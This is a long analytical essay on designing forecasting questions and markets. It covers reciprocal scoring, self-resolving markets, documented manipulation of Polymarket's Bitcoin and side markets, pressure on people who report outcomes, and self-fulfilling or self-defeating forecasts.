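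In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, so they can win by all answering 0 without doing any research.

Karger and colleagues argue that 500 million is the only answer that remains if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work. This seems too strong, because if Bob expects Charlie to answer 0, Bob cannot win the prize whatever he does and has no reason to work. The same is true of Charlie if he expects Bob to answer 0. One diligent forecaster would have even less effect in the method's actual form, because one person barely moves the median of a large group. The method works only if most forecasters are diligent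 and know that the others are.

Honest reporting becomes more secure if forecasters care even slightly about being right for its own sake, a case Karger and colleagues also model. Suppose everyone privately believes 500 million, and reports an average that gives 10% weight to this belief and 90% to what they expect the others to report. If they expect the others to say 0, they will say 50 million. But if they expect the others to say 50 million, they will say 95 million. Only at 500 million do their reports match what they expect from each other. A small concern for the truth has the same effect here as a 5% chance of a real resolution has in a market.

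Private information remains a problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have read it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help with information that only one person could have, like the overheard plan for a war. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

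In the first of two tests, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that could be checked a few weeks later, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group was offered prizes for the best Brier scores. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, was offered prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

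The study is good evidence that ordinary people will try to be accurate when they are predicting an expert panel's answers, but it is weaker evidence for questions that nobody can check. Its 17 superforecasters, who were presumably the panel, were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. This gave them a reason to be right that two groups who only predict each other don't have.

The second test is closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. The teams' rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

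Accurate forecasting would make the teams agree, but so would a beauty contest or reading the same studies. The forecasters also estimated total deaths without any new policy, which people could check. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country reported almost 317,000 in the first nine months. These misses show that the teams could agree and still be far off. They do not show that the method failed, since Brier scoring might have done no better.

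### Markets that end at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster as the stand-in for the truth. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private evidence, and reports a probability once. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome, and each earlier trader's score depends on how much they improved on the report before theirs. If the last report is r, a trader who moved the forecast from p to q scores

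r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For example, if the last report is 80%, a trader who moved the forecast from 50% to 70% scores 0.167, and one who moved it from 50% to 80% scores 0.193. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

The fee exists because a trader can mislead the next one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first trader's evidence will put the true chance at either 49% or 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing. Suppose the evidence points to 49%. If the first trader reports 49%, the second will report about the same, and the first will score almost zero. If the first trader claims 99%, the second will believe them and report about 99%, and the first will score about 0.64.

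Such a lie stops being profitable when enough traders report after it, because their evidence outweighs it. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. If every trader has an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time, six later traders are enough. The market would then pay the last six traders a flat fee. With a 2% chance of ending after each report, it would last for 50 traders on average, and each trader would have about an 11% chance of being among the last six. Traders don't know in advance whether they will be, so they all have a reason to report carefully.

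Under these rules, honesty is an equilibrium. A trader who expects the others to be honest does strictly best by being honest too. The proof assumes that traders are rational, are risk-neutral and start from the same beliefs, and that all of them know this. Each trader's evidence must be informative but not close to conclusive, and it must be independent of the other traders' evidence given the truth. Independence is the hardest condition to meet in practice. If everyone after the first trader has read the same mistaken article, 20 later reports contain no more evidence than one.

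Traders could also settle into other equilibria. If everyone repeats 50%, a trader who has better information and reports 80% loses 0.22 points, while one who repeats 50% loses nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this equilibrium less plausible because everyone scores zero, and honest trading scores higher. But if finding evidence costs more than the expected score, traders may prefer to repeat the last report and collect nothing. They could instead all swap the meanings of yes and no, which scores as well as honesty if the market starts at 50%, though it is hard to see how strangers would coordinate on this. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly research to future work, and describe experiments with real traders as the most important next step.

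### Markets on a platform's own odds

In September 2024, Polymarket listed a side market where traders bet on which presidential candidate would be the favourite in its main election market. Struct's *Favorite to win on Polymarket this Friday* gives the rules and trading data. The two candidates' prices were compared every minute from noon to 3 pm on 6 September, and the side market resolved to the candidate with the higher price for more of those minutes. It had 871 traders and $8 million in trading volume. The Block's *Trump extends lead over Harris on Polymarket to seven percentage points* reported main market odds of 53% for Donald Trump and 46% for Kamala Harris, apparently on 5 September.

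The economist Rajiv Sethi reports in *A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation* (2024) that contracts on Harris in the side market cost about 3 cents that morning and more than 20 cents around noon. A group of traders, one of them with about $2.5 million, then bet heavily on Harris and against Trump in the main market to push Harris into the lead. One trader had bought around 140,000 of the side contracts for just over $11,000 and would have gained about $130,000 on them if Harris had led for most of the window.

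The attempt failed, and Trump stayed ahead. The traders recovered most of their money by selling what they had bought. Sethi puts their loss at a few thousand dollars, while Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports that the largest trader's profile showed a loss of more than $52,000, which may include other bets. Either loss was small compared with the possible prize.

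The attempt was harder because the traders had to keep Harris ahead for over an hour, not just at one moment, and because the main contracts would eventually pay out on the election result. Anyone who thought Harris was overpriced therefore had a reason to sell to the traders, which would not be true in a market that resolves by its own closing price.

Sethi argues that these side markets serve no legitimate purpose and that Polymarket should stop listing them. He also takes seriously the statistician Andrew Gelman's charge that such trading amounts to "interfering with democracy", since a candidate who seems to be losing may raise less money and attract fewer volunteers. The measured effects of polls and forecasts on voters give little reason to expect such harm from a price change that lasts an afternoon. The case against the side markets is still strong, because traders can profit from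 them by making the main price wrong.

Polymarket continued to list markets on its own odds. Struct's *Favorite to win on Polymarket one day after debate* shows $7 million of trading in a similar market five days later, and Struct's *Favorite to win on Polymarket one week after debate* shows $3 million in another. Later markets were on whether Polymarket's odds of American military engagement with Venezuela would exceed 50%, and whether its odds on a candidate for president of Honduras would exceed 30%. These attracted much less money, about $3,200 and $32,500 respectively.

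Traders have also lost money on Manifold. The creator of *Whales vs. Minnows*, a self-referential market there, wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that someone had earlier lost about $6,000 in another such market. Manifold refunded the creator's own losses, but the creator questioned that decision because refunds encourage other people to take similar risks.

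## Traders who change the price or the event for profit

The traders who tried to make Kamala Harris the favourite on Polymarket moved the price to profit from a side bet on it. Most contracts pay out on something outside the market, so changing the price and changing the event are separate acts. A candidate's supporters might buy contracts on him to make voters and donors think he is winning. An employee who has bet that a product will launch late might delay the launch to win the bet.

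### When moving the event pays

Suppose an employee holds N contracts that each pay $1 if the launch is late, and can raise the chance of a late launch by Δ. Causing the delay pays if

N × Δ > C,

where C is the cost to the employee of acting, including the risk of getting caught. With 2,000 contracts and a rise from 30% to 80%, the expected gain is $1,000. If the employee has a 5% chance of losing a job worth $80,000, the expected cost is $4,000, so the delay isn't worth it. With 20,000 contracts the gain is $10,000, and it is. The price the employee paid for the contracts doesn't matter, because that money is already spent.

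N is the easiest for a market's organiser to control. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes an automated market maker, used by Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies, that always quotes a price. A setting called b determines how much trading it takes to move that price. A trader who pushes the price of a late launch from p to nearly $1 wins about b × ln(1/p) if the launch is late. With b at $100 and a starting price of 30 cents, the trader wins about $120. The employee could win more if colleagues kept pushing the price back down by selling. A low b reduces these winnings, but it also gives honest traders little reason to do research.

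### Paying forecasters to want the right outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, asked what it would cost to remove the motive for harm completely. Their examples are a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage terrorism, and a company market on a product release, which might encourage sabotage. They call a forecasting scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards a forecaster for an action that harms the organiser (the principal). Such a scheme may still reward helpful actions, such as working late to finish the product.

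Suppose a company starts with a 50% forecast of an on-time launch. Each developer may change the forecast once and receives $100 times the resulting reduction in the Brier loss. A developer who lowers the forecast from 50% to 10% gains $24 if the launch is late and loses $56 if it is on time, and so is $80 better off with a late launch. If the company also pays the developer $100 for an on-time launch, the developer receives $24 if the launch is late and $44 if it is on time, and no longer has a motive for sabotage. The developer still does best by forecasting honestly, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast.

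Every developer who could delay the launch needs a bonus, so the cost grows with the number of developers. Without bonuses, the company pays only for the total improvement from the first forecast to the last, which cannot cost more than $25 however many developers take part. If 50 developers each find the forecast near 50%, their bonuses come to $5,000. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as a scheme that need not be principal-aligned. They find a similar result when the organiser's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

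The requirement is stricter than most companies need, because it ignores C. If no developer would risk their job for $80, the company can skip the bonuses. But bonuses would hardly help in a public market on terrorism, because the organiser does not know which traders could carry out an attack, and one person could collect several bonuses by opening several accounts.

Some traders can settle the outcome by voting. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who first trade on an outcome and then help decide it. A UMA holder who owns contracts on a Polymarket question and votes on how it resolves is in much the same position. Freeman and colleagues (2017) showed that combining a limit on how much each person can bet with suitable payments at the voting stage can restore the incentive to vote honestly.

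### Pushing a price to influence people

Someone who pushes a price to influence the people who see it expects to lose money on the trades, but the loss can be small. On Manifold, an automated market maker holds pools of yes and no contracts and keeps the product of their sizes constant. If each pool holds 1,000 contracts, the price is 50%. A buyer can raise it to 55% by spending about 105.5 units of Manifold's currency on 201 yes contracts. If the chance of the event is 50%, those contracts together are worth 100.5 units on average, so the buyer's expected loss is about 5 units.

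In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether such pushes last. In each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. Other traders partly reversed the pushes, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but after 60 days prices were still shifted in the direction of the original push. Pushes faded more in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another platform had a market on the same question. A smaller push may also last better than a large one, because the resulting price still looks plausible.

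Manifold's traders could do little with their winnings except donate them to charity, which may have made them slow to correct prices. However, a follow-up experiment in markets where traders could redeem the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

These findings seem to conflict with a 2009 argument by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, summarised in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). If a manipulator pays 55 cents for a contract worth 50, a trader who knows its value can profit by 5 cents by selling it. Such profits attract informed traders, so prices can be more accurate with manipulators than without them. Laboratory experiments and historical cases mostly support this view, since other traders discounted the manipulators' orders or prices soon recovered.

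Hanson and Oprea's argument is compatible with Rasooly and Rozzi's results because it concerns average accuracy when traders expect manipulation and can profit from correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi made single, unexpected pushes to prices, and a trader who sees an unexplained rise of five points may reasonably think that somebody has learned something. Their experiment shows that traders cannot be relied on to undo every push, especially in a quiet market, but it does not test whether a market that manipulators often target becomes more accurate over time.

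Larger budgets probably make a trader's effect on the price last longer. In simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a rich trader with a biased view moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The effect was temporary, but lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Since Trump won, the bet may have been well informed, and the size of a bet is weak evidence of its motive.

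A trader who pays to move the price gains from it only if somebody reacts to the price. Voters seem to react weakly to forecasts, so a single official who follows a forecast is a better target. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study a city that decides how much to spend on flood barriers by averaging experts' reported chances of extreme weather. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from exaggerating. They prove that if the city's spending depends on the reports at all, no payment scheme with a limited budget can always prevent experts from distorting the decision. As with the Brier score, a tiny misreport barely reduces the expert's payment.

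Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest distortion the city can guarantee is about

(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n),

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the city's budget for paying them, n is the number of experts, and ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the average forecast. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, while making spending twice as responsive quadruples it.

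Bribes are easier to guard against than interests the experts already have. Suppose a construction company promises an expert a percentage of whatever the city spends. The company must pay that percentage on the whole amount, including what the city would have spent anyway, but the bribe gains it only the profit on the increase. If the city has enough money to pay experts for accuracy, it can make the increase so small that the company loses money on the bribe.

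### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The best-documented case of traders apparently changing an outcome to win a bet involves Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and a new window opens every five minutes. The official price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Because traders keep those prices close together, a large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, can move the official price too. Bitcoin's price changes by about 0.07% in the median window, so a small price movement can change which side wins.

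Dai and colleagues compared net order flow on Binance, the difference between what impatient buyers and impatient sellers trade, before and after the launch. In the last ten seconds of each window, it was about 50% higher after the launch. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still close to even odds, when pushing the price is most likely to decide the result. About a tenth of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds after an ordinary window, and about a quarter after a near-even one, which should not happen when a price moves on real news.

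They then selected the 10% of windows (about 1,600) with the largest late order flow relative to the rest of the same window. In near-even windows, the underdog won 65% of the time when the late flow favored it, compared with 41% in normal windows. When the market price implied at least a 90% chance for one side, that side lost 34% of the time if the late flow went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

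If a trader holds 20,000 contracts on such an underdog and buys enough Bitcoin to raise its chance of winning from 1% to 34%, the expected gain on the contracts is $6,600. The strategy is profitable on average if buying the Bitcoin and selling it again costs less than that.

The 34% figure probably overstates how often deliberate pushes succeed, because a rush of selling on real news would also count as a push and would defeat some favourites. Most of the late price movement did not reverse, which suggests that some of it reflected information. Late trading was heaviest where it was most likely to change who got paid, which is stronger evidence of deliberate pushing than the 34% figure.

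Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each account, or wallet. They classed 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five of the push windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Together they made $8.2 million in push windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in push windows, and market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, lost $0.6 million.

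These totals depend partly on luck, because a rule that selects wallets for their profits will include some lucky ones. Applying the same rule to 1,600 random windows would show how much luck contributed. The Binance records also do not identify traders, so nobody can check whether the people who pushed the price owned the wallets that profited. Market makers normally earned about $215 a window but lost $381 in a window with a push. The selection rule may also explain part of this fall, because Dai and colleagues counted any market maker who met the profit test as a manipulator.

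**Hedging as an explanation.** Dai and colleagues give two reasons to reject hedging as the explanation for the pushes. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and might buy Bitcoin as protection, which could raise the price without any intent to manipulate it. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Pushes still overturned a third of these windows. Second, the market makers' exposure built up steadily through the five minutes, so they should have bought Bitcoin steadily too. Instead, cumulative net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and net buying in the last ten seconds was about $1.7 million.

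The first reason does not apply to near-even windows, where a contract's value can change sharply in the last few seconds, so hedging could explain some of the late trading there. Manipulation still seems the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, though how much manipulators took is less certain.

The trading against manipulators that Hanson and Oprea describe offers little protection here. Traders who know what Bitcoin is worth can sell to the manipulator at a profit, but if the price returns to normal ten seconds after the window closes, the contract has already paid out.

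In Dai and colleagues' model, a manipulator can hurt people who never trade with them. Market makers on the Bitcoin exchange learn to suspect that late purchases are attempts to push the price up, so they raise their prices by less after each one. This makes Bitcoin easier to trade but its price less informative. An ordinary late purchase also becomes less likely to reverse a price fall from early in the window. In one example, an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents for an "up" contract, but its chance of paying out falls from 50% to 47%.

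### Longer windows and average prices

The model suggests that longer windows reduce manipulation because Bitcoin's price is more likely to move so far from its starting point that one push cannot change the winner. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% at the times it settled, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

This comparison is weaker evidence for longer windows than it looks. If Bitcoin's movements are independent from minute to minute, a typical fifteen-minute move is about 1.7 times a typical five-minute one, so near-even finishes should be only about 40% rarer. Even the fifteen-minute windows that finished close had little extra trading, although pushing the price would have been profitable in them. The data come from the months before the five-minute contract existed, and traders may not yet have learned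 to push the price.

The evidence for averaging prices is better. Dai and colleagues first posted their paper on 30 June 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would stop settling on a single price. From 14 August the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a price push in the last ten seconds counted for a sixth as much.

| | 20 May to 6 August | 14 August to 31 October |
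|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Rise in late order flow since before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain side's losses with a push against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain side's losses in normal windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected wallets in push windows | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Late trading also stopped concentrating in near-even windows. This is stronger evidence than the change in who won, because an average also makes real news in the last ten seconds less likely to change the result. Part of the fall in profits would be expected in any group selected for past success, and only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute.

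Other exchanges already use similar protections. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on the volume-weighted average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes/no options on its Nasdaq-100 index settle on the closing auction, which pools many people's orders into one price. Dai and colleagues also suggest settling at a random moment or limiting how many contracts each trader can hold, which reduces N directly.

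### Pressure on the people who decide or report the outcome

Averaging cannot protect a question whose answer depends on one person's report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), which quotes Fabian's account, reports that gamblers had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel. Intercepted missiles did not count, so Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground meant that some gamblers would lose.

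The gamblers asked Fabian to change his report, and when he did not, they kept writing. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. A gambler offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him. A man who said the report would cost his side $900,000 threatened to spend at least that much to "finish" him, and messages mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings.

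The missile had already landed, so the gamblers could only try to change the evidence. The profit condition still applies, because an anonymous threat costs almost nothing to send, and raising the chance of a changed report by one percentage point is worth $9,000 to someone with $900,000 at stake.

An official may be able to change the outcome without threatening anyone. Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, give the example of Federal Reserve officials betting on their own interest-rate decision. They argue that other traders would then spend less effort studying the economy and more guessing what the officials will do. They also quote the European Union's markets regulator, which found prediction markets "rife with insider trading".

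An official who bets on a decision already made is insider trading, which takes money from other traders but makes the price more accurate. Changing the decision to win a bet harms everyone the decision affects, and C does not include that harm unless the official expects punishment. Hanke and Koppl's evidence is that two Federal Reserve officials traded heavily in 2020, while the central bank was supporting the markets. That was a conflict of interest, but it does not show that either official changed a policy for profit.

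### The US rule on contracts open to manipulation

American law makes exchanges partly responsible for preventing manipulation. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a licensed exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, reaffirmed in a 2026 advisory that this requirement applies to event contracts. Dai and colleagues cite both the Act and the advisory, and argue that contracts on asset prices raise exactly the concern behind the rule. Hanke and Koppl are sceptical of the CFTC because its chairman, Michael Selig, publicly promotes prediction markets.

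The Bitcoin case suggests that an exchange cannot apply this standard by looking only at a contract's subject. The question in the five-minute contract was almost the same before and after August 2026, but the change from a single price to an average made the contract much harder to manipulate.

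## Writing questions that forecasts will influence

Question writers can limit a forecast's influence by averaging the settlement price, as Polymarket did. They can also shorten the time between publication and resolution, control who sees the forecast, ask about a different event, or state how the forecast assumes people will respond. Each change loses some of the information the original question would have provided.

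### Shorter horizons

A forecast can influence an event only if people have time to react and their reactions have time to take effect. A short horizon therefore mainly reduces influence through governments and other slow decision-makers. It does little to reduce influence through depositors, who can withdraw their money in an afternoon, and it can make it easier for a trader to influence the outcome deliberately, as in the five-minute Bitcoin windows.

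Epidemic forecasters used short horizons during the COVID-19 pandemic. In autumn 2020, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues collected 13 teams' forecasts of weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead (*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 2021). They had added the longer case forecasts during the summer, when restrictions hardly changed. By autumn, they judged that case numbers more than 12 days ahead depended too much on restrictions governments had not yet decided, so their public dashboard showed only the one- and two-week forecasts by default. They considered deaths predictable for up to four weeks, because deaths follow infections with a long delay.

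The results support this distinction. For German cases one week ahead, the teams' combined forecast had an error 38% lower than a naive forecast that repeated the previous week's number. Two weeks ahead, its error was only 2% lower for cases but 58% lower for deaths. Many models kept predicting growth in cases in early November, after a partial lockdown and new testing rules had probably flattened the curve. The naive forecast also did well partly by luck, since cases in Germany were roughly level for about half the period.

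*Estimation of exogenous drivers to predict COVID-19 pandemic* describes a similar pattern in Austria. A prediction starting in mid-October matched reported cases for two weeks, until a light lockdown began. Another matched them for two and a half weeks, until the government lifted a hard lockdown.

None of this shows that forecasts caused the lockdowns. A short horizon limits the effect of any policy change, whatever prompted it, but a two-week forecast also gives a government little time to prevent anything.

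### Hiding or delaying the forecast

If nobody sees a forecast until the event is over, readers and officials cannot react to it or use it. A site could show the forecast only to a bank regulator, which would prevent depositors from reacting but not the regulator. It could also publish each forecast a month late to let people check the forecasters' record, though a month-old forecast of 60% might still frighten depositors.

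A forecast may be accurate only while it is secret. For example, if publishing any estimate of the chance of a bank run would frighten depositors, a secret estimate can be accurate until it leaks.

Hiding the forecast does not remove a bettor's motive to change the event, because the payout does not depend on who saw the price. Hiding the forecast is also impractical in an ordinary prediction market, where traders need to know the price.

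Metaculus, a forecasting site that does not use betting, hides the community's forecast when a question opens. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, this stops the first few forecasts from biasing later ones. Hiding the forecast does little to stop it from influencing the event, since readers can react as soon as it appears. Metaculus has also stopped allowing new private questions, so a regulator who wanted confidential forecasts about a named bank would have to get them elsewhere.

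### Asking about an earlier cause

A writer can ask about something that has already happened but nobody has reported yet. In mid-January, for example, a site could ask what bond losses a bank will report for 31 December. Depositors and officials who read the forecast cannot change those losses, and a bettor could change the answer only by influencing the bank's accounts.

The reader then has to work out how likely the bank is to fail. Suppose forecasters give large losses a 20% chance, and the bank would fail 30% of the time with large losses and 2% of the time without them. The chance of failure is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%. The forecast provides only the 20%, so the reader must estimate the other two numbers, which, unlike the 20%, depend on whether depositors panic.

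Even with this change, an alarming forecast of losses could start a run on the bank. The forecast would still be accurate, because the run could not change December's losses.

### Rules on events that people can change

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to avoid "harmful self-fulfilling or self-negating effects". According to the guidelines, Metaculus weighs a question's benefits against its risks and will not launch one that poses a significant risk. The word "harmful" seems to allow questions where forecasting a disaster helps people prevent it. The guidelines acknowledge that such effects are hard to assess but offer no test for identifying them.

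Metaculus offers a test for questions that people with a stake might try to influence. The writer imagines someone who cares enough about the answer to interfere, and checks that doing so would not be illegal or harmful. A question about a bombing fails, but a question about how many trees a city will plant mostly passes, because the easiest way to change the answer is to plant more trees. Metaculus allows exceptions where the forecast is clearly of wide public interest.

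The large betting markets also restrict who can trade. In March 2026, Polymarket announced a rule barring anyone with enough authority or influence to affect an outcome from trading on it. Kalshi's *Policy* describes how the US-regulated exchange blocks political figures and sports professionals from relevant markets. These rules weaken the motive to change the event, but they also keep out some of the people who know most about it.

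Kalshi also scores proposed markets for "outcome concentration risk", which is lower for broad, decentralised processes, so a national election should carry less of this risk than a decision by one official. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the US regulator has asked exchanges to consult it before opening certain markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation.

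Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* does not ban questions that resolve according to forecasts themselves, but Manifold may leave these self-referential markets out of its rankings and stop subsidising them. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* discourages resolution criteria that depend on other Metaculus questions, though the stated reason is that such links hide complexity and cause misunderstandings.

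### Stating the response

The writer can also make people's response to the forecast part of the question. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios. If governments respond to a high-emissions projection by cutting emissions, the world moves to a different scenario, which does not show that the projection was wrong.

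Asking for conditional forecasts reduces the influence that forecasts have on the outcome through decision-makers, but it leaves out the overall probability of the event. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall, for example, still has to judge which scenario is likely. Forecasters who give several conditional forecasts may also have reasons to misreport some of them, as in decision markets.

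Bracher and colleagues point out that most scenarios never happen, so nobody can score them directly against later data. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the actions that might be taken, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that will not be taken. Results can provide evidence only about observational correctness.

Forecasts with an unstated assumption are even harder to judge. Most models in the German and Polish study did not anticipate policy changes, so Bracher and colleagues suggest reading the models' output as projections under constant restrictions. Suppose such a model projects 100,000 weekly cases, and a new lockdown reduces the number to 60,000. The model's error would be 40,000, even if there would have been exactly 100,000 cases without the lockdown.

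### Warnings that succeed by being wrong

A person who warns of a catastrophe usually hopes that people will prevent it. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that climate scientists' direst predictions probably won't come true, partly because they led to investment in green technology. But according to the post, the scientists worry that if they allow for this response in their forecasts, people will relax and do less. The post recommends giving two forecasts, one that assumes society does not respond and one that assumes it does.

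A reader suggested in a comment on the post that many unconditional warnings are best understood as forecasts of the "default trajectory", the course events will take unless people change it. The 2014 Ebola forecast, for example, assumed no further intervention.

The same reader disagrees that such cases are paradoxical, because an accurate unconditional forecast exists whenever the probability of the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. If nobody is alarmed, the chance is 60%. The accurate unconditional forecast is 40%, because publishing it prompts enough precautions to reduce the chance to 40%.

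The example also shows why the scientists are right to worry. If they publish 60%, the actual chance falls to 30%. If they then publish 30% because people are responding, precautions weaken and the chance rises to 45%. A forecast of 40% avoids this mistake because it includes only the precautions it will prompt. But it leaves the catastrophe more likely than the 60% warning did, so a scientist who wants to prevent the catastrophe may still prefer to publish the default, which is honest if it is clearly labeled as the default. The reader considers discontinuous responses atypical, but they are plausible where officials act at a fixed threshold, and then there may be no accurate unconditional forecast.

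**What counts as the default.** "Default" could mean that nobody takes any precautions, that current policies continue, or that people do whatever they would have done without this forecast. The post suggests that unstated assumptions about the default explain some of the disagreement about the risks of AI. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of a disaster is 30% without strict regulation and 5% with it. If one thinks regulation is 20% likely and the other 80%, their overall forecasts are 25% and 10%. If each instead gives the chance of disaster only for the case they consider more likely, their forecasts are 30% and 5%, and they seem to disagree more. The post gives no data on how much of the real disagreement arises this way.

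**Scoring a default that never happens.** If people respond to a warning and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have worked, or there may never have been much danger. A forecaster can excuse almost any false alarm by saying afterwards that the prediction was only about the default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had responded. Forecasters who underestimate how far society will adapt, a tendency the writer Stefan Schubert calls *sleepwalk bias*, could use the same excuse.

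Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating the default in advance and choosing one that sometimes happens, such as no new restrictions for four weeks. The four-week periods without new restrictions would still be a biased sample, because governments are less likely to add restrictions when the danger seems low. Modellers can also deposit their model beforehand, so that someone can later enter the measures governments took and compare the result with events. This tests how well the model describes what happened under those measures, but it gives only indirect evidence about what would have happened under the default.

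### An outbreak

Metaculus once asked when the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare "the next Public Health Emergency of International Concern". The question resolved as 23 July 2022. The answer depends on an official decision as well as on disease. An alarming forecast could encourage the WHO to declare an emergency, or prompt countries to contain an outbreak before it needs to. Metaculus' checklist tells writers to decide whether they want to predict a source's behaviour or the underlying truth. A writer who wants to know how fast a disease is spreading could ask:

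> How many cases of mpox will German health authorities record from Monday 11 January to Sunday 24 January 2027? Forecasting closes at 12:00 UTC on 11 January. The question resolves as the total, by date of reporting, in the Robert Koch Institute's public database on 8 February 2027. If the database is unavailable, the Institute's next published total for those two weeks counts. If it publishes none by 30 April 2027, the site annuls the question.

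Many of the people whose cases appear in that total will have caught the disease before the forecast closes, so new precautions can have only a limited effect. But if an alarming forecast leads more people with symptoms to see a doctor and get tested, recorded cases will rise even if infections do not. The new question also gives no information about a global emergency a year from now.

### A bank failure

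Polymarket asked:

> Which banks will fail by June 30?

ClearMarket (2026), a directory of prediction markets, lists 19 markets under this question, with about $516,000 of trading by 3 June. Each market published a named bank's chance of failure, which gives depositors a reason to react. Some of these probabilities came from very little trading. BetaPoly's *Which banks will fail by June 30?*, which displays Polymarket's data, showed a 5% chance of failure for BNY after $118 of trading and 1% for Deutsche Bank after about $168,000. Someone who wanted to make BNY look weak could probably have done so cheaply.

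Another Polymarket question, shown by Struct, names no bank and resolves yes if any US bank fails by the end of 2026. This gives depositors little reason to leave one bank for another, but the failure of a single tiny bank is enough for a yes. A version that says more about a crisis is:

> Will US banks with combined assets of more than $50 billion fail between 1 January and 30 June 2027? A bank counts if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's Failed Bank List, as it stands on 31 July 2027, gives a closing date in that period. Its assets are those in its last quarterly report before closing.

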